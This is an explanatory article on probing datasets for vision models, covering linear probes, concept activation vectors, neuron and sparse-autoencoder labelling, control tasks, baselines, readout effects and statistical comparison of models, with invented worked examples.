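# Test sets for probing vision model features across concepts, visual styles and cultures

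## What a probing dataset is and how it is used

A probing dataset is a collection of images, labelled by content, that researchers run through a vision model to study the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A vision model is a neural network that takes in pixels and produces an output such as a category or the outline of an object. Its builders choose the architecture and the training task, but they do not specify what the intermediate numbers should represent. Some of these numbers track things people have words for, such as wheels, stripes or the colour red, and researchers use the labelled images to find out which ones do.

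A researcher might want to know whether a vision model represents "teapot", meaning that something inside the model changes reliably when a teapot is in the picture. Photographs with and without teapots give a first answer, but they don't show whether the same internal signal appears for a teapot in a line drawing or for a Japanese teapot with a straight side handle. The first answer may also be wrong if every teapot in the collection stands on a laid table, because the signal could be a response to the table.

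### Representations, features and concepts

A network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. An image's representation at a given layer is the set of numbers that layer produces for it. Many current models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep one list of numbers per patch, plus an extra list, the class token, that gathers information from the whole image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a mid-sized version that turns an image 224 pixels square into 196 patches and a class token, each with 768 numbers, which 12 layers revise in turn. The class token suits a yes-or-no label for the whole image, while patch representations suit labels that mark where an object is.

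A feature is anything in a representation that gives a single value per image or patch and may respond to something recognisable. It can be a neuron (one of the 768 numbers), a direction (a weighted sum of all of them), or a unit of the learned dictionaries described later. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as any notion that people can describe in natural language and use to label an image or part of one. Examples include an object ("teapot"), a part ("spout") and a material ("porcelain"). Training does not guarantee that a feature will match a concept.

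CLIP is one of two families of models that recur in this field. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training adjusts an image network and a text network together so that each image's representation ends up close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch.

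DINO models learn from images alone. Training adjusts a "student" network so that its output for one crop of an image matches a "teacher" network's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this approach, with *DINOv3* using a core collection of 1,689 million web images.

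### The linear probe

The simplest test for "teapot" is a small classifier on top of the frozen model. Write h for the representation of an image at the chosen layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the image contains a teapot. Fitting the probe changes w and b and leaves the model alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the method, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 94% of test photographs after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, so a finding about "the model" is really a finding about one layer of it.

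A probe learns a concept only from the labelled images. Fitting can settle on any direction that separates the images marked "teapot" from the rest, so if the teapots appear on laid tables, a direction that tracks tablecloths will work nearly as well. The tablecloth is then a confound, a property that occurs with the concept and lets the probe succeed without it. Testing on held-out images from the same source does not expose the problem, because the tablecloths are in those too. The set can also be too small. If h contains more numbers than there are images to fit on, a probe can memorise its examples, which is one of several reasons why probe scores need controls.

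Testing whether a model's features also work for drawings requires a different set of test images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and then tested them on pencil sketches of the same categories. Accuracy fell from 83.2% on photographs to 62.2% on sketches with DINOv2 representations, and from 79.7% to 53.5% with CLIP. CLIP did worse on sketches even though it learns from captions, which can link a drawing and a photograph through a shared word. The two models also differ in their training images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

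### Scoring a probe

The table lists invented outputs of a teapot probe for ten images, from highest p to lowest. The probe flags an image when p is above 0.5.

| Rank | Image | Teapot? | p | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White china teapot, photograph | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| 2 | China teapot on a laid table, photograph | yes | 0.92 | yes |
| 3 | Laid table with cups only | no | 0.81 | yes |
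| 4 | Japanese side-handled teapot, photograph | yes | 0.66 | yes |
| 5 | Kettle | no | 0.58 | yes |
| 6 | Watering can | no | 0.35 | no |
| 7 | Vase | no | 0.22 | no |
| 8 | Teapot, line drawing | yes | 0.15 | no |
| 9 | Dog on a sofa | no | 0.04 | no |
| 10 | Street at night | no | 0.01 | no |

The base rate is the share of images that contain the concept, here 4 in 10, or 0.40. Accuracy is the share of images on which the probe and the label agree. The probe correctly flags three teapots and correctly leaves four images without teapots unflagged, so its accuracy is 7 in 10, or 0.70. That is only 0.10 higher than the accuracy of a probe that answers "no" for every image, which would be 0.60.

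Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a teapot, here 3 in 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of images with a teapot that the probe flags, here 3 in 4, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.67, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

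All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold. Average precision uses only the ranking, so it needs no threshold. It averages the precision at each row that holds a teapot, counting from the top of the table. Here the four values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and their average is 0.81. The drawn teapot lowers the average because it ranks eighth.

Base rates can change a score while the model and the probe stay the same. The probe above wrongly flags a third of the images without teapots. If the same four teapots were placed among 96 other images and the probe erred at the same rate, it would wrongly flag 32 of them. Recall would still be 0.75, but precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.09. Base rates also differ between real datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found dogs in 12.0% of the images in Pascal and 0.5% of those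 in ADE20k, both widely used datasets. Average precision also depends on the base rate, since a random ranking scores roughly the base rate. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues therefore compared concepts of different frequency using a normalised version that puts them all on one assumed base rate.

### Concept activation vectors

The weights w of a fitted probe define a direction in the representation along which the probe's teapot score increases. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV). To compute one, an analyst gathers positive images of the concept and negative images, typically random photographs, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups using one layer's activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30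 positive images, which they collected from a search engine.

Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), then tests whether the direction matters to a classifier's answer. For example, if a scene classifier has the class "dining room", one calculates for each dining-room image whether a tiny step along the teapot CAV would raise or lower the dining-room output. This is the sign of ∇h_k(f(x))·v, where f(x) is the layer's representation of image x, h_k computes the class output from it and v is the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of dining-room images for which the output would rise. A DINO model has no class outputs, so one can compute a CAV for it but no TCAV score until someone attaches a classifier.

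Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random sets. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random negatives, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against chance results but not confounds. If all the positive images show laid tables, each of the 500 vectors will partly represent tablecloths. To check for confounds, Kim and colleagues sort other images by their similarity to the CAV and inspect the top results. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the first three showed pinstripes, because the CAV had also captured the clothes of the people in the example pictures.

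Negative examples should be chosen as carefully as positive ones. If the negatives for "teapot" are random street scenes and animals, the learned direction may represent little more than "crockery". Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which use a related concept as the negative set. With kettles or jugs as negatives, the direction would have to capture what is particular to teapots.

### Naming neurons by overlap

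One can also start from the model's side, with a neuron, and look for the concept that fits it. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised for the convolutional networks of the time, set the pattern. In such a network each unit produces a map of activations over the image. The method records these maps for a collection in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials (the collection, Broden, has its own place among the concept-labelled sets). It keeps only the locations where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% across the whole collection. It then compares the surviving regions with the outlines for every concept, using intersection over union:

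IoU = area in both / area in at least one of the two

If a unit's active regions cover 8,000 pixels, the teapot outlines cover 10,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both, the IoU is 3,000/15,000, or 0.20. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts qualified, they chose the one with the highest IoU.

The procedure can only name concepts that are labelled in the probing dataset. As Bau and colleagues acknowledged, a unit that matches a missing concept cannot score well. It may also get a wrong name. The threshold always selects the top 0.5% of locations, so a unit that detects teapots still has "active" regions in a dataset without teapots, perhaps on kettles, and the procedure compares those regions with the available labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the procedure to the same network with two datasets. It labelled neuron 239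 "pool-table" with ADE20k images and "horse" with Pascal images, and both scores were above the 0.04 cut-off.

Labels that are too general or too specific cause an error that is harder to notice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" applies to every image that activates the neuron, and "dog" applies to no image that leaves it inactive, so each label looks perfect by one measure. IoU distinguishes them, at 0.50 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". If the dataset had no "pet" label, the neuron would be recorded as a dog detector. (The paper treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction, so its "precision" is what the table above calls recall, and vice versa.) Of the 18 metrics they tested, only five responded correctly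 when labels were randomly removed or added, among them IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

### Matching the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites a representation in terms of a larger dictionary of units, called latents, only a few of which are active for any one image. In its basic form it computes

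z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, z holds the latents and ĥ is a reconstruction of the original h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, which pushes most latents to zero. Olson and colleagues used dictionaries 8 to 32 times as large as the representation.

Sparse autoencoder latents come without names. To name them, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, count a latent as on when its value is above zero. They use F1 to score how well each latent's on/off pattern matches a human label, then give the label to the latent with the highest score. They also developed more elaborate matching scores.

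One set of images is used to train the SAE and another to name its latents, and either can mislead. An SAE trained only on photographs has no examples from which to learn a latent for drawn teapots. The labelled set can mislead when a concept is split across several latents. Suppose one latent responds to china teapots and another to cast-iron ones. If the labelled teapots are all china, the first latent gets a high F1 and the name "teapot", and the second goes unnoticed. Klotz and colleagues also stress that a match is only a correlation. The latent may be responding to the background or to an object that usually appears alongside the labelled one.

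### Training sets and accuracy benchmarks

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the original dataset, used to train the model, from the probing dataset, used to train and test the probe. He points out that a probe's score depends on both datasets, the model and the type of probe. The probing dataset must also be split. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of theirs for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the reported results.

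The pretraining and probing datasets can overlap. Siméoni and colleagues used only ImageNet images, without their labels, in 10% of DINOv3's training batches. ImageNet's teapot images are therefore a poor test of how DINOv3 handles unfamiliar teapots.

An accuracy benchmark also consists of labelled images, but it scores a model's output. For example, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the candidate categories, and Radford and colleagues report that it matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. That result does not show which layer or feature encodes the concept "teapot". *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes a probe, which is meant to measure how easily a property can be decoded from a representation, from an ordinary classifier, which is meant to perform well.

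Probing and benchmarking are harder to tell apart for models without class outputs, because researchers usually benchmark these models by training a linear classifier on their frozen representations. Caron and colleagues reported 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet for DINO this way. The calculation is the same as in probing, but the figure averages over a thousand categories of photographs, so a model could reach it even if its teapot classifier recognised every china teapot and missed every drawn one.

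## What a probe score shows about a vision model

Suppose a linear probe on DINOv2 correctly sorts 95% of held-out pictures into those with a teapot and those without. It is tempting to conclude that DINOv2 represents "teapot", but that conclusion depends on several assumptions that the 95% cannot support by itself:

1. The representation supplied the answer, and the probe did not learn to recognise teapots from scratch during fitting.
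2. The probe responds to teapots and not to something that accompanies them in these pictures.
3. The numbers that reached the probe include what the model computed about teapots. This matters most when a score is low.
4. The model itself makes use of what the probe found. People do not always mean this when they say "represents", but they often draw conclusions that need it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

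A probe is a classifier, so it can learn to recognise a concept that its input doesn't represent. Testing it on held-out images shows whether it has merely memorised its examples, but not whether the input represents the concept. A probe's success reveals less about its input when the probe is more powerful. For example, a large neural network can learn to recognise teapots from raw pixels and do well on new pictures, yet nobody would say that the pixels represent teapots.

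*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a measure called selectivity for probes of language models. The experimenter fits the same kind of probe twice, once on the real labels and once on a control task with random labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In the paper's control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising words.

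The same idea carries over to photographs. Take 200 objects, half of them teapots, photograph each one ten times, and toss a coin for each object to decide its control label. Put some photographs of every object in the fitting set and some in the test set. Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on "teapot" and 62% on the coin-toss labels, a selectivity of 33 points, while a larger probe scores 97% and 91%, a selectivity of 6. The larger probe has the better score, but it is also good at remembering individual objects, so its 97% is weaker evidence about the representation. (These figures are invented.)

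Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind in *Response Wide Shut?* on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Most of the models they studied have three stages: an image encoder, a projection that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and a language decoder that writes the answer. The researchers fitted linear probes at each stage and, for one model, LLaVA-NEXT, fitted them again with shuffled labels. The results for its image encoder were as follows.

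| Task | Guessing | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal) | 6.6% | 97.3% | 10.4% | 86.9 |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 6.6% | 90.4% | 4.7% | 85.7 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 94.4% | 23.8% | 70.6 |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.4 |

Chandhok and colleagues take the low scores on shuffled labels as support for their probes. The strength of that support depends on how the labels are shuffled. If every image gets its own random label, nothing connects a held-out image to its label, so a probe of any size will score near chance on held-out images. This control can reveal a faulty evaluation or an unbalanced set of answers, but it cannot distinguish a probe that reads the representation from one that learned the task. Hewitt and Liang's control can distinguish them because the same words appear with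 the same random labels in both the fitting and held-out data. For images, the experimenter has to create that repetition, as in the coin-toss example, or report how well the probe fits the shuffled labels on the images used to fit it.

### Baselines without a trained model

Another check is to measure how well a probe scores without anything the model has learned. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) has an unusually full set of such baselines. The study, which concerns the separation of an object (figure) from its surroundings (ground), ran photographs with one dominant object each through 25 vision transformers. It then fitted linear probes to label each patch as object or background, leaving out patches that straddle the boundary.

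The simplest baseline records how often each location belonged to the object in the fitting photographs, then predicts the same map for every test image. It gets 79.8% of patches right because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. A probe score of 80% would therefore be no evidence of vision, even though it sounds respectable for a yes-or-no task. The probes on the trained models scored between 95.8% and 98.2%.

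The study also included probes fitted to copies of the same networks with random weights. An untrained network's output still varies with position, colour and edges in the input, and a linear probe can use all of these. The random-weight score therefore measures how well the architecture and the probe perform together before the network is trained. The random-weight probes performed much worse than the probes on trained networks, so the figure-ground signal comes from training.

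A third, stronger baseline is a simple rule that is given the true outline of each region and picks the object by area alone. It scored 92.4%. The trained models were not given outlines, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the result shows how predictable these photographs are. A network that could divide an image into regions would need very little understanding of objects to pick the right one.

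To find out which cues the probes relied on, the researchers kept the outlines of the test photographs and filled the regions with random textures or flat colours. They made six variants of each image, some with the fills swapped between object and background and some with the object split into two differently filled parts. They did not refit the probes. A probe that had learned that objects tend to have one sort of surface and backgrounds another should have failed on these images.

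Most did not. The probe on the large BEiT-3 model scored 98.6%, slightly better than on the original photographs, and 16 of the 25 scored above 94%. The weakest, on the base version of FlexiViT, an image classifier, fell from 95.8% to 85.8%. That still looks well clear of the position map, which stays at 79.8% because the outlines have not moved. A measure that takes the probe's confidence into account is less forgiving. It compares the probe's cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the right answer, with that of the position map:

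information gain explained = 1 − (cross-entropy of probe) / (cross-entropy of position map)

The score is 0 for a probe that does no better than the map and 1 for a perfect probe. FlexiViT's probe score fell from 0.73 on photographs to 0.16 on images with replaced textures, while BEiT-3's rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

Replacing the textures leaves the size of each region unchanged, and the area rule scored 94.4% on the altered images, higher than nine of the 25 probes. The result therefore rules out texture as the main cue for most models, but not size. A further test used random shapes surrounded by background. The shape was small in half the images and covered more than half the picture in the rest. The area rule dropped to 66.0% and the position map to 72.1%. The probes scored from 78.7% to 98.6%, and size or position cannot explain the scores at the upper end.

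### When the probe reads the style

The altered images broke the link between an object and its usual texture. A probing dataset assembled from mixed sources may contain similar links, and the size of the error they cause is easy to work out.

Suppose 90% of the teapot images in a collection are paintings, but only 10% of the images without teapots are. This could easily happen if the teapots came from a museum website and the rest from a photograph archive. A probe could then learn nothing about teapots and answer "yes" whenever it detects a painting. The table shows how such a probe does on two test sets of 1,000 images, one with the same mix as the fitting set and one with equal numbers of every combination of subject and style.

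| Image | Matched test | Balanced test | Probe's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot, painting | 450 | 250 | yes | yes |
| Teapot, photograph | 50 | 250 | no | no |
| No teapot, painting | 50 | 250 | yes | no |
| No teapot, photograph | 450 | 250 | no | yes |
| **Share correct** | **90%** | **50%** | | |

The probe scores 90% on the matched test and 50%, which is chance level, on the balanced one. A held-out sample from the same collection is a matched test, so it will not reveal the problem. A shuffled-label control will not reveal it either, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to style as well as their link to teapots.

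Real probes are more likely to mix the two cues. Say the probe recognises teapots correctly in a share c of the images, whatever their style, and falls back on style for the rest. Then

matched accuracy = c + 0.9(1 − c)
balanced accuracy = c + 0.5(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, the probe scores 95% on the matched test and 75% on the balanced test. The 95% probe at the start of this section could therefore be guessing from the style half the time. As c varies from 0 to 1, scores on the matched test stay between 90% and 100%, so quite different probes look almost the same. The balanced test separates them more, with scores from 50% to 100%.

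Reporting accuracy separately for each row of the table also helps, because an average over the whole test set hides the fact that the half-and-half probe gets every painted teapot right but only half of the photographed ones. A reversed test, in which 10% of the teapot images and 90% of the others are paintings, is harder still, and the style-only probe would score 10% on it.

Balancing one confound leaves the others in place. A set with equal numbers of painted and photographed teapots may still show every teapot on a table. It is also not always obvious what to balance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) found that a DINOv3 probe for telling freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on the rail tracks.

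When a probe turns out to read the style, the fault may lie with the fitting images and not with the model. The representation may contain a good teapot direction that the probe missed because style was enough to separate the fitting images. Refitting the probe on a balanced set can check this. Refitting made a large difference in one test from the figure-ground study, which used images divided into four columns and counted the two with mirror-symmetric edges as the figure. Probes fitted on photographs scored between 50.1% and 56.7%, close to chance. Fitting new probes directly on symmetry images raised the score for the large DINOv2 model from 55.2% to 81.8%. The patches do carry information about symmetry, but the direction that separates objects from backgrounds in photographs captures little of it.

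A probe fitted on the altered images measures whether a linear classifier can extract a property at all. If the probe is instead fitted on photographs and tested on altered images, its score measures whether the signal it found in photographs depends on that property. A report that gives only one of these scores is hard to interpret unless it says which.

### Information that the readout discards

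A model may represent a concept even when the probe score is low, because the probe often receives only part of what the model computed. Many evaluations give the probe a single vector per image, either the class token or the average of all the patch vectors. Going from several hundred patch vectors to one, a step researchers call the readout, can lose a great deal of information.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) holds the encoder fixed and changes only the readout. The encoder is SigLIP, a model trained on images and text similarly to CLIP, which produces 729 patch vectors of 1,152 numbers each. The main test images show a small target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe must name the target's colour and shape from six possible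 combinations. Some of the other objects are decoys that share the target's colour or shape, but only the target has one of the six combinations.

They compared four readouts:

- the model's own summary vector;
- the average of all patches;
- a "foveated" readout, named after the fovea, the part of the eye that gives sharp central vision;
- an "oracle" that averages only the patches covering the target, which the experimenters mark for it.

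The foveated readout scores each patch by how well it matches a query vector, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the patches. Fitting adjusts the query and the probe together, using only the class labels and not the target's location.

With the target alone on a white background, probes on all four readouts classified it almost perfectly. The test with clutter paired each scene with an edited copy in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. The swap changed the correct answer but kept the scene's total number of red objects, circles and so on. A pair counted as correct only if the probe got both scenes right, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time. The summary vector scored 3.2%, the average 3.5%, the foveated readout 93.5% and the oracle 99.3%.

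To explain the failure, Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how much each readout changes when it should and when it should not. Write z for the vector that a readout produces, with each coordinate rescaled to the same spread. The signal S is the average squared change in z when the target changes and the clutter's positions stay the same. The nuisance N is the average variance of z across scenes with the same target and different clutter. The nuisance-to-signal ratio is

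NSR = N / S

and a low value is good. Since S is a squared difference and N a variance, edits that moved z by equal amounts would give a ratio of 0.5, so a ratio of 1 already means that the clutter has the larger effect. For the averaged patches the ratio was 7.0 in scenes with 10 to 19 distractors and 15.4 in scenes with 40 or more. For the foveated readout it stayed near 0.3 throughout.

Averaging causes this by diluting changes to the target. If a change to the target affects M of the N_p patches in an image and shifts those patches by d on average, the average over all patches moves by only (M/N_p)·d. For a small object that touches 6 of 729 patches, the average moves by 0.8% of d, and the squared change, which enters S, shrinks to about 0.007% of its size. Changes in the clutter affect many more patches, so averaging shrinks them far less. A weighted sum that puts most of its weight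 on the target avoids both problems.

The ordinary accuracy of the pooled readouts was misleading on its own. A linear probe on the averaged patches scored 62.8% in the least cluttered scenes and 40.4% in the most cluttered, where guessing would give 16.7%. On the edited pairs, the same probe scored 2.8%, exactly the chance level. It seems to have relied on the overall mix of colours and shapes in the scene. A slightly larger probe's accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the extra decoys had the other target shape. The confound resulted from the loss of information, because pooling hid the target and the probe was fitted to something else that correlated with the label.

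One objection is that the foveated readout has an extra vector to fit, which makes it a more powerful probe that might learn the task itself. The paper's results partly answer this. Replacing the linear probe on the pooled readouts with a small neural network barely improved their scores on the edited pairs, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gap. The ordering was the same with CLIP and SigLIP 2.

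The gap was smaller on photographs. Each image contained two objects of the same kind in different colours, and the task was to name the colour of each, for example of the upper and the lower animal. The pooled readouts got both right in about 4% of pairs and the foveated one in 17.0%, while a baseline given only the question did so in 2.3%. The oracle scored 33.0%, but it is unclear what that figure represents. The main text describes it as an average over the patches in the object's box, whereas the appendix describes an enlarged crop of the box, which would show the object to the encoder at a larger size than in the full picture.

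Chandhok and colleagues also averaged the patches before fitting their probes. In the larger of two versions of LLaVA-1.5, the probe on the image encoder identified the spatial relation between two objects correctly in 50.5% of cases. They attribute this score to the encoder losing spatial information. But the same model's written answers were correct 74.0% of the time, and a language model without the image scored 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Since the decoder receives the picture only through the encoder, the encoder's output must contain more information about spatial relations than the probe recovered from the averaged patches. The averaging probably caused some of the apparent loss.

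### Information that the model does not use

The dog breeds in the same study show the reverse pattern. A probe on LLaVA-NEXT's image encoder identified the breed in 90.4% of cases, and one placed after the projection did so in 87.2%. When Chandhok and colleagues asked the model in words, it answered correctly only 31.0% of the time. With a language decoder of 34 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the accuracy of the written answers rose to 49.4%, still far below that of the probe.

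The suspected cause is the training that connects the image encoder to the language decoder, since only 0.17% of the examples in one widely used dataset for this training concern dog breeds. The encoder represents breeds in the sense that a linear probe can recover them, but the complete model mostly fails to use this information. The probe's score of 90.4% is almost 60 points too high as a measure of what the complete model can do.

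An image encoder on its own may give no answer to compare with the probe, and without class outputs a TCAV score can't be computed either. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* states that its probes show which cues the figure-ground signal depends on, but not whether the networks use that signal for anything else. The same is true of most concept probes. The experiment usually supports only the claim that "teapot" is linearly decodable at layer 9, not the stronger claim that the model uses a teapot feature.

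### Comparing two models

Researchers often want to know which of two models represents a concept better. If a probe scores 85% on model A and 83% on model B, the difference could have several causes besides how well each model represents the concept.

The length of the representation can affect comparisons between models. The SigLIP model above has 1,152 numbers per patch, the large CLIP model 1,024 and the base DINO models 768. A longer vector gives the probe more weights, which makes it easier to memorise examples and pick up confounds. One precaution is to use validation images to tune the probe's penalty on large weights separately for each model, and to report a control task for each. Another is to compress all representations to the same length, for instance by keeping the same number of principal components, the directions along which the representation varies most. Compression can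 discard a rare concept that accounts for little of the variation, so it makes sense to report the comparison with and without compression.

Differences in patch size also make models harder to compare. The Perception Encoder base model in the figure-ground study takes images 512 pixels square and divides them into 1,024 patches, while the base CLIP model divides its smaller input into 196. The study excludes patches that straddle a boundary, and a coarse grid has proportionally more of them, so the two models were scored on slightly different parts of the image. When labels apply to regions, converting every prediction to a common grid would make the comparison fairer.

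A probe score also depends on which layer is probed. In the figure-ground study, the information was usually easiest to decode from the middle layers, and in some models it declined towards the end. Comparing final layers would penalise those models. It is more sensible to compare each model's best layer, provided that layer is chosen using validation images rather than test images. Otherwise a model with 24 layers gets twice as many chances of a lucky score as a model with 12. Even then, the selected layer may suit only one kind of image. In the study, layers were chosen using photographs, and later layers in some models responded more strongly to convex or parallel outlines than the chosen layers did. Probes on early layers beat chance on photographs but fell to about chance on the altered images, which suggests that they had found a superficial cue.

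The models may also have seen the test images before, as DINOv3 has with ImageNet. Supervised classifiers are often trained on ImageNet and its labels, and people outside the company that built CLIP cannot easily check its training data. A model trained on a collection may have fitted that collection's particular mix of subjects, camera angles and backgrounds, even if it has not memorised individual images. New photographs, or images published after both models' training data were collected, give a cleaner comparison. If neither is available, evaluators can report scores on familiar and unfamiliar collections separately and check whether the ranking changes.

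### Testing the difference

Even when these differences are controlled, a gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. Suppose models A and B classify the same 1,000 images. Both are right on 790 and both are wrong on 110. Only model A is right on 60, and only model B is right on 40. Model A's accuracy is then 85% and model B's is 83%.

Since the models agree on 900 images, those images cannot favour either one. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, considers only the other 100. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go to A as to B, so A's share should be about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The test statistic is

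z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 20 / 10 = 2

which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.046. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.057. The difference is therefore at the edge of what people usually call significant, and it would be unwise to make much depend on which side of 0.05 it falls. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images would give z = 1.2 and waste most of the information, because it ignores the fact that both models tend to fail on the same hard pictures.

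The paired test treats the 1,000 images as independent. This is reasonable for comparing the models on more images of the same concepts, but too optimistic for judging which model represents concepts better in general, because then the concepts are also a sample. Suppose the images cover 20 concepts, with 50 images each. Model A leads by ten images on each of four concepts, model B leads by ten on each of two, and they tie on the other 14. A still leads by 20 images overall, but that lead depends on six concepts that happened to be in the set.

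To account for this, one can resample whole concepts. This means drawing 20 concepts from the original 20 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputing the gap between the models on all the images of each concept drawn. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the gap would vary with a different choice of concepts. In this example, the standard error grows from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, which was roughly 0 to 4 points, becomes roughly −3 to 7, so there is no longer much reason to prefer model A.

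Resampling by concept does not always widen the interval, because the width depends on how unevenly A's advantage is spread across concepts. If A had been ahead by exactly one image on every concept, each resample would give the same 2-point gap. The method is unreliable with only a handful of concepts, since they are too small a sample to show much about how concepts vary.

The unit of comparison can also be the model. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* compares the base and large versions of 12 model families with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 12 differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly have the same sign. On photographs, the large version scored higher in ten families and 0.1 points lower in the other two (p = 0.003). The advantage was also significant on replaced textures (p = 0.007), but not for convexity (p = 0.064)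 or symmetry (p = 0.52). Such a test supports a statement about large and small models in general, which a single pair of models could not support, however many images were used.

### Probe scores and features that people can recognise

A researcher who finds that "teapot" is decodable may then look for a teapot feature, expecting models with better probe scores to have clearer features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested that expectation in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), using six vision transformers: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and two image classifiers trained with labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final representation and showed people what individual latents respond to.

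To choose the latents, they took 559 ImageNet images from different broad categories and, for each model and image, picked the three latents that contributed most to the classification. Participants saw an artificial image generated to activate the latent strongly, nine natural images that activate it, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Localizability.** The participant sees a new image and clicks where the latent should be active. The score compares the activation at that point with the rest of the heatmap, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click.
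- **Semanticity.** The participant describes in a few words what the latent represents. One score measures how well the description matches the latent's top images, using CLIP to compare text and image. Another measures how far different people's descriptions of the same latent agree.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The base-sized classifier trained with labels had a localizability score of 86, compared with about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP and about 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. The four newer models also scored lower than that classifier on both semanticity measures. Participants were on average most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and the lowest agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature. However, the images and categories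 came from ImageNet, the standard training material for supervised classifiers, which may have favoured the older models.

The study compared these scores with performance on three tasks, including ImageNet classification and image region labelling, both measured with linear probes on the frozen models. None of the correlations was significant. The rank correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 (p = 0.33), and the correlation between region labelling and the match of descriptions to images was −0.77 (p = 0.07). The study describes capability and interpretability as largely orthogonal, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, and a rough 95% interval around −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54. The study therefore gives no evidence that models with better probe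 scores have more recognisable features, and it does not rule out that they have less recognisable ones.

Colin and colleagues also found that assumed chance levels can be wrong. Earlier studies showed people images that strongly and weakly activated a neuron, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this with uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the neuron did not respond to. When scores were measured from those baselines, the original study's ranking of the two models reversed. In both these tests and probing, researchers should measure the chance level for each model instead of assuming it. The random-weight and position-only baselines provide that measurement for probes.

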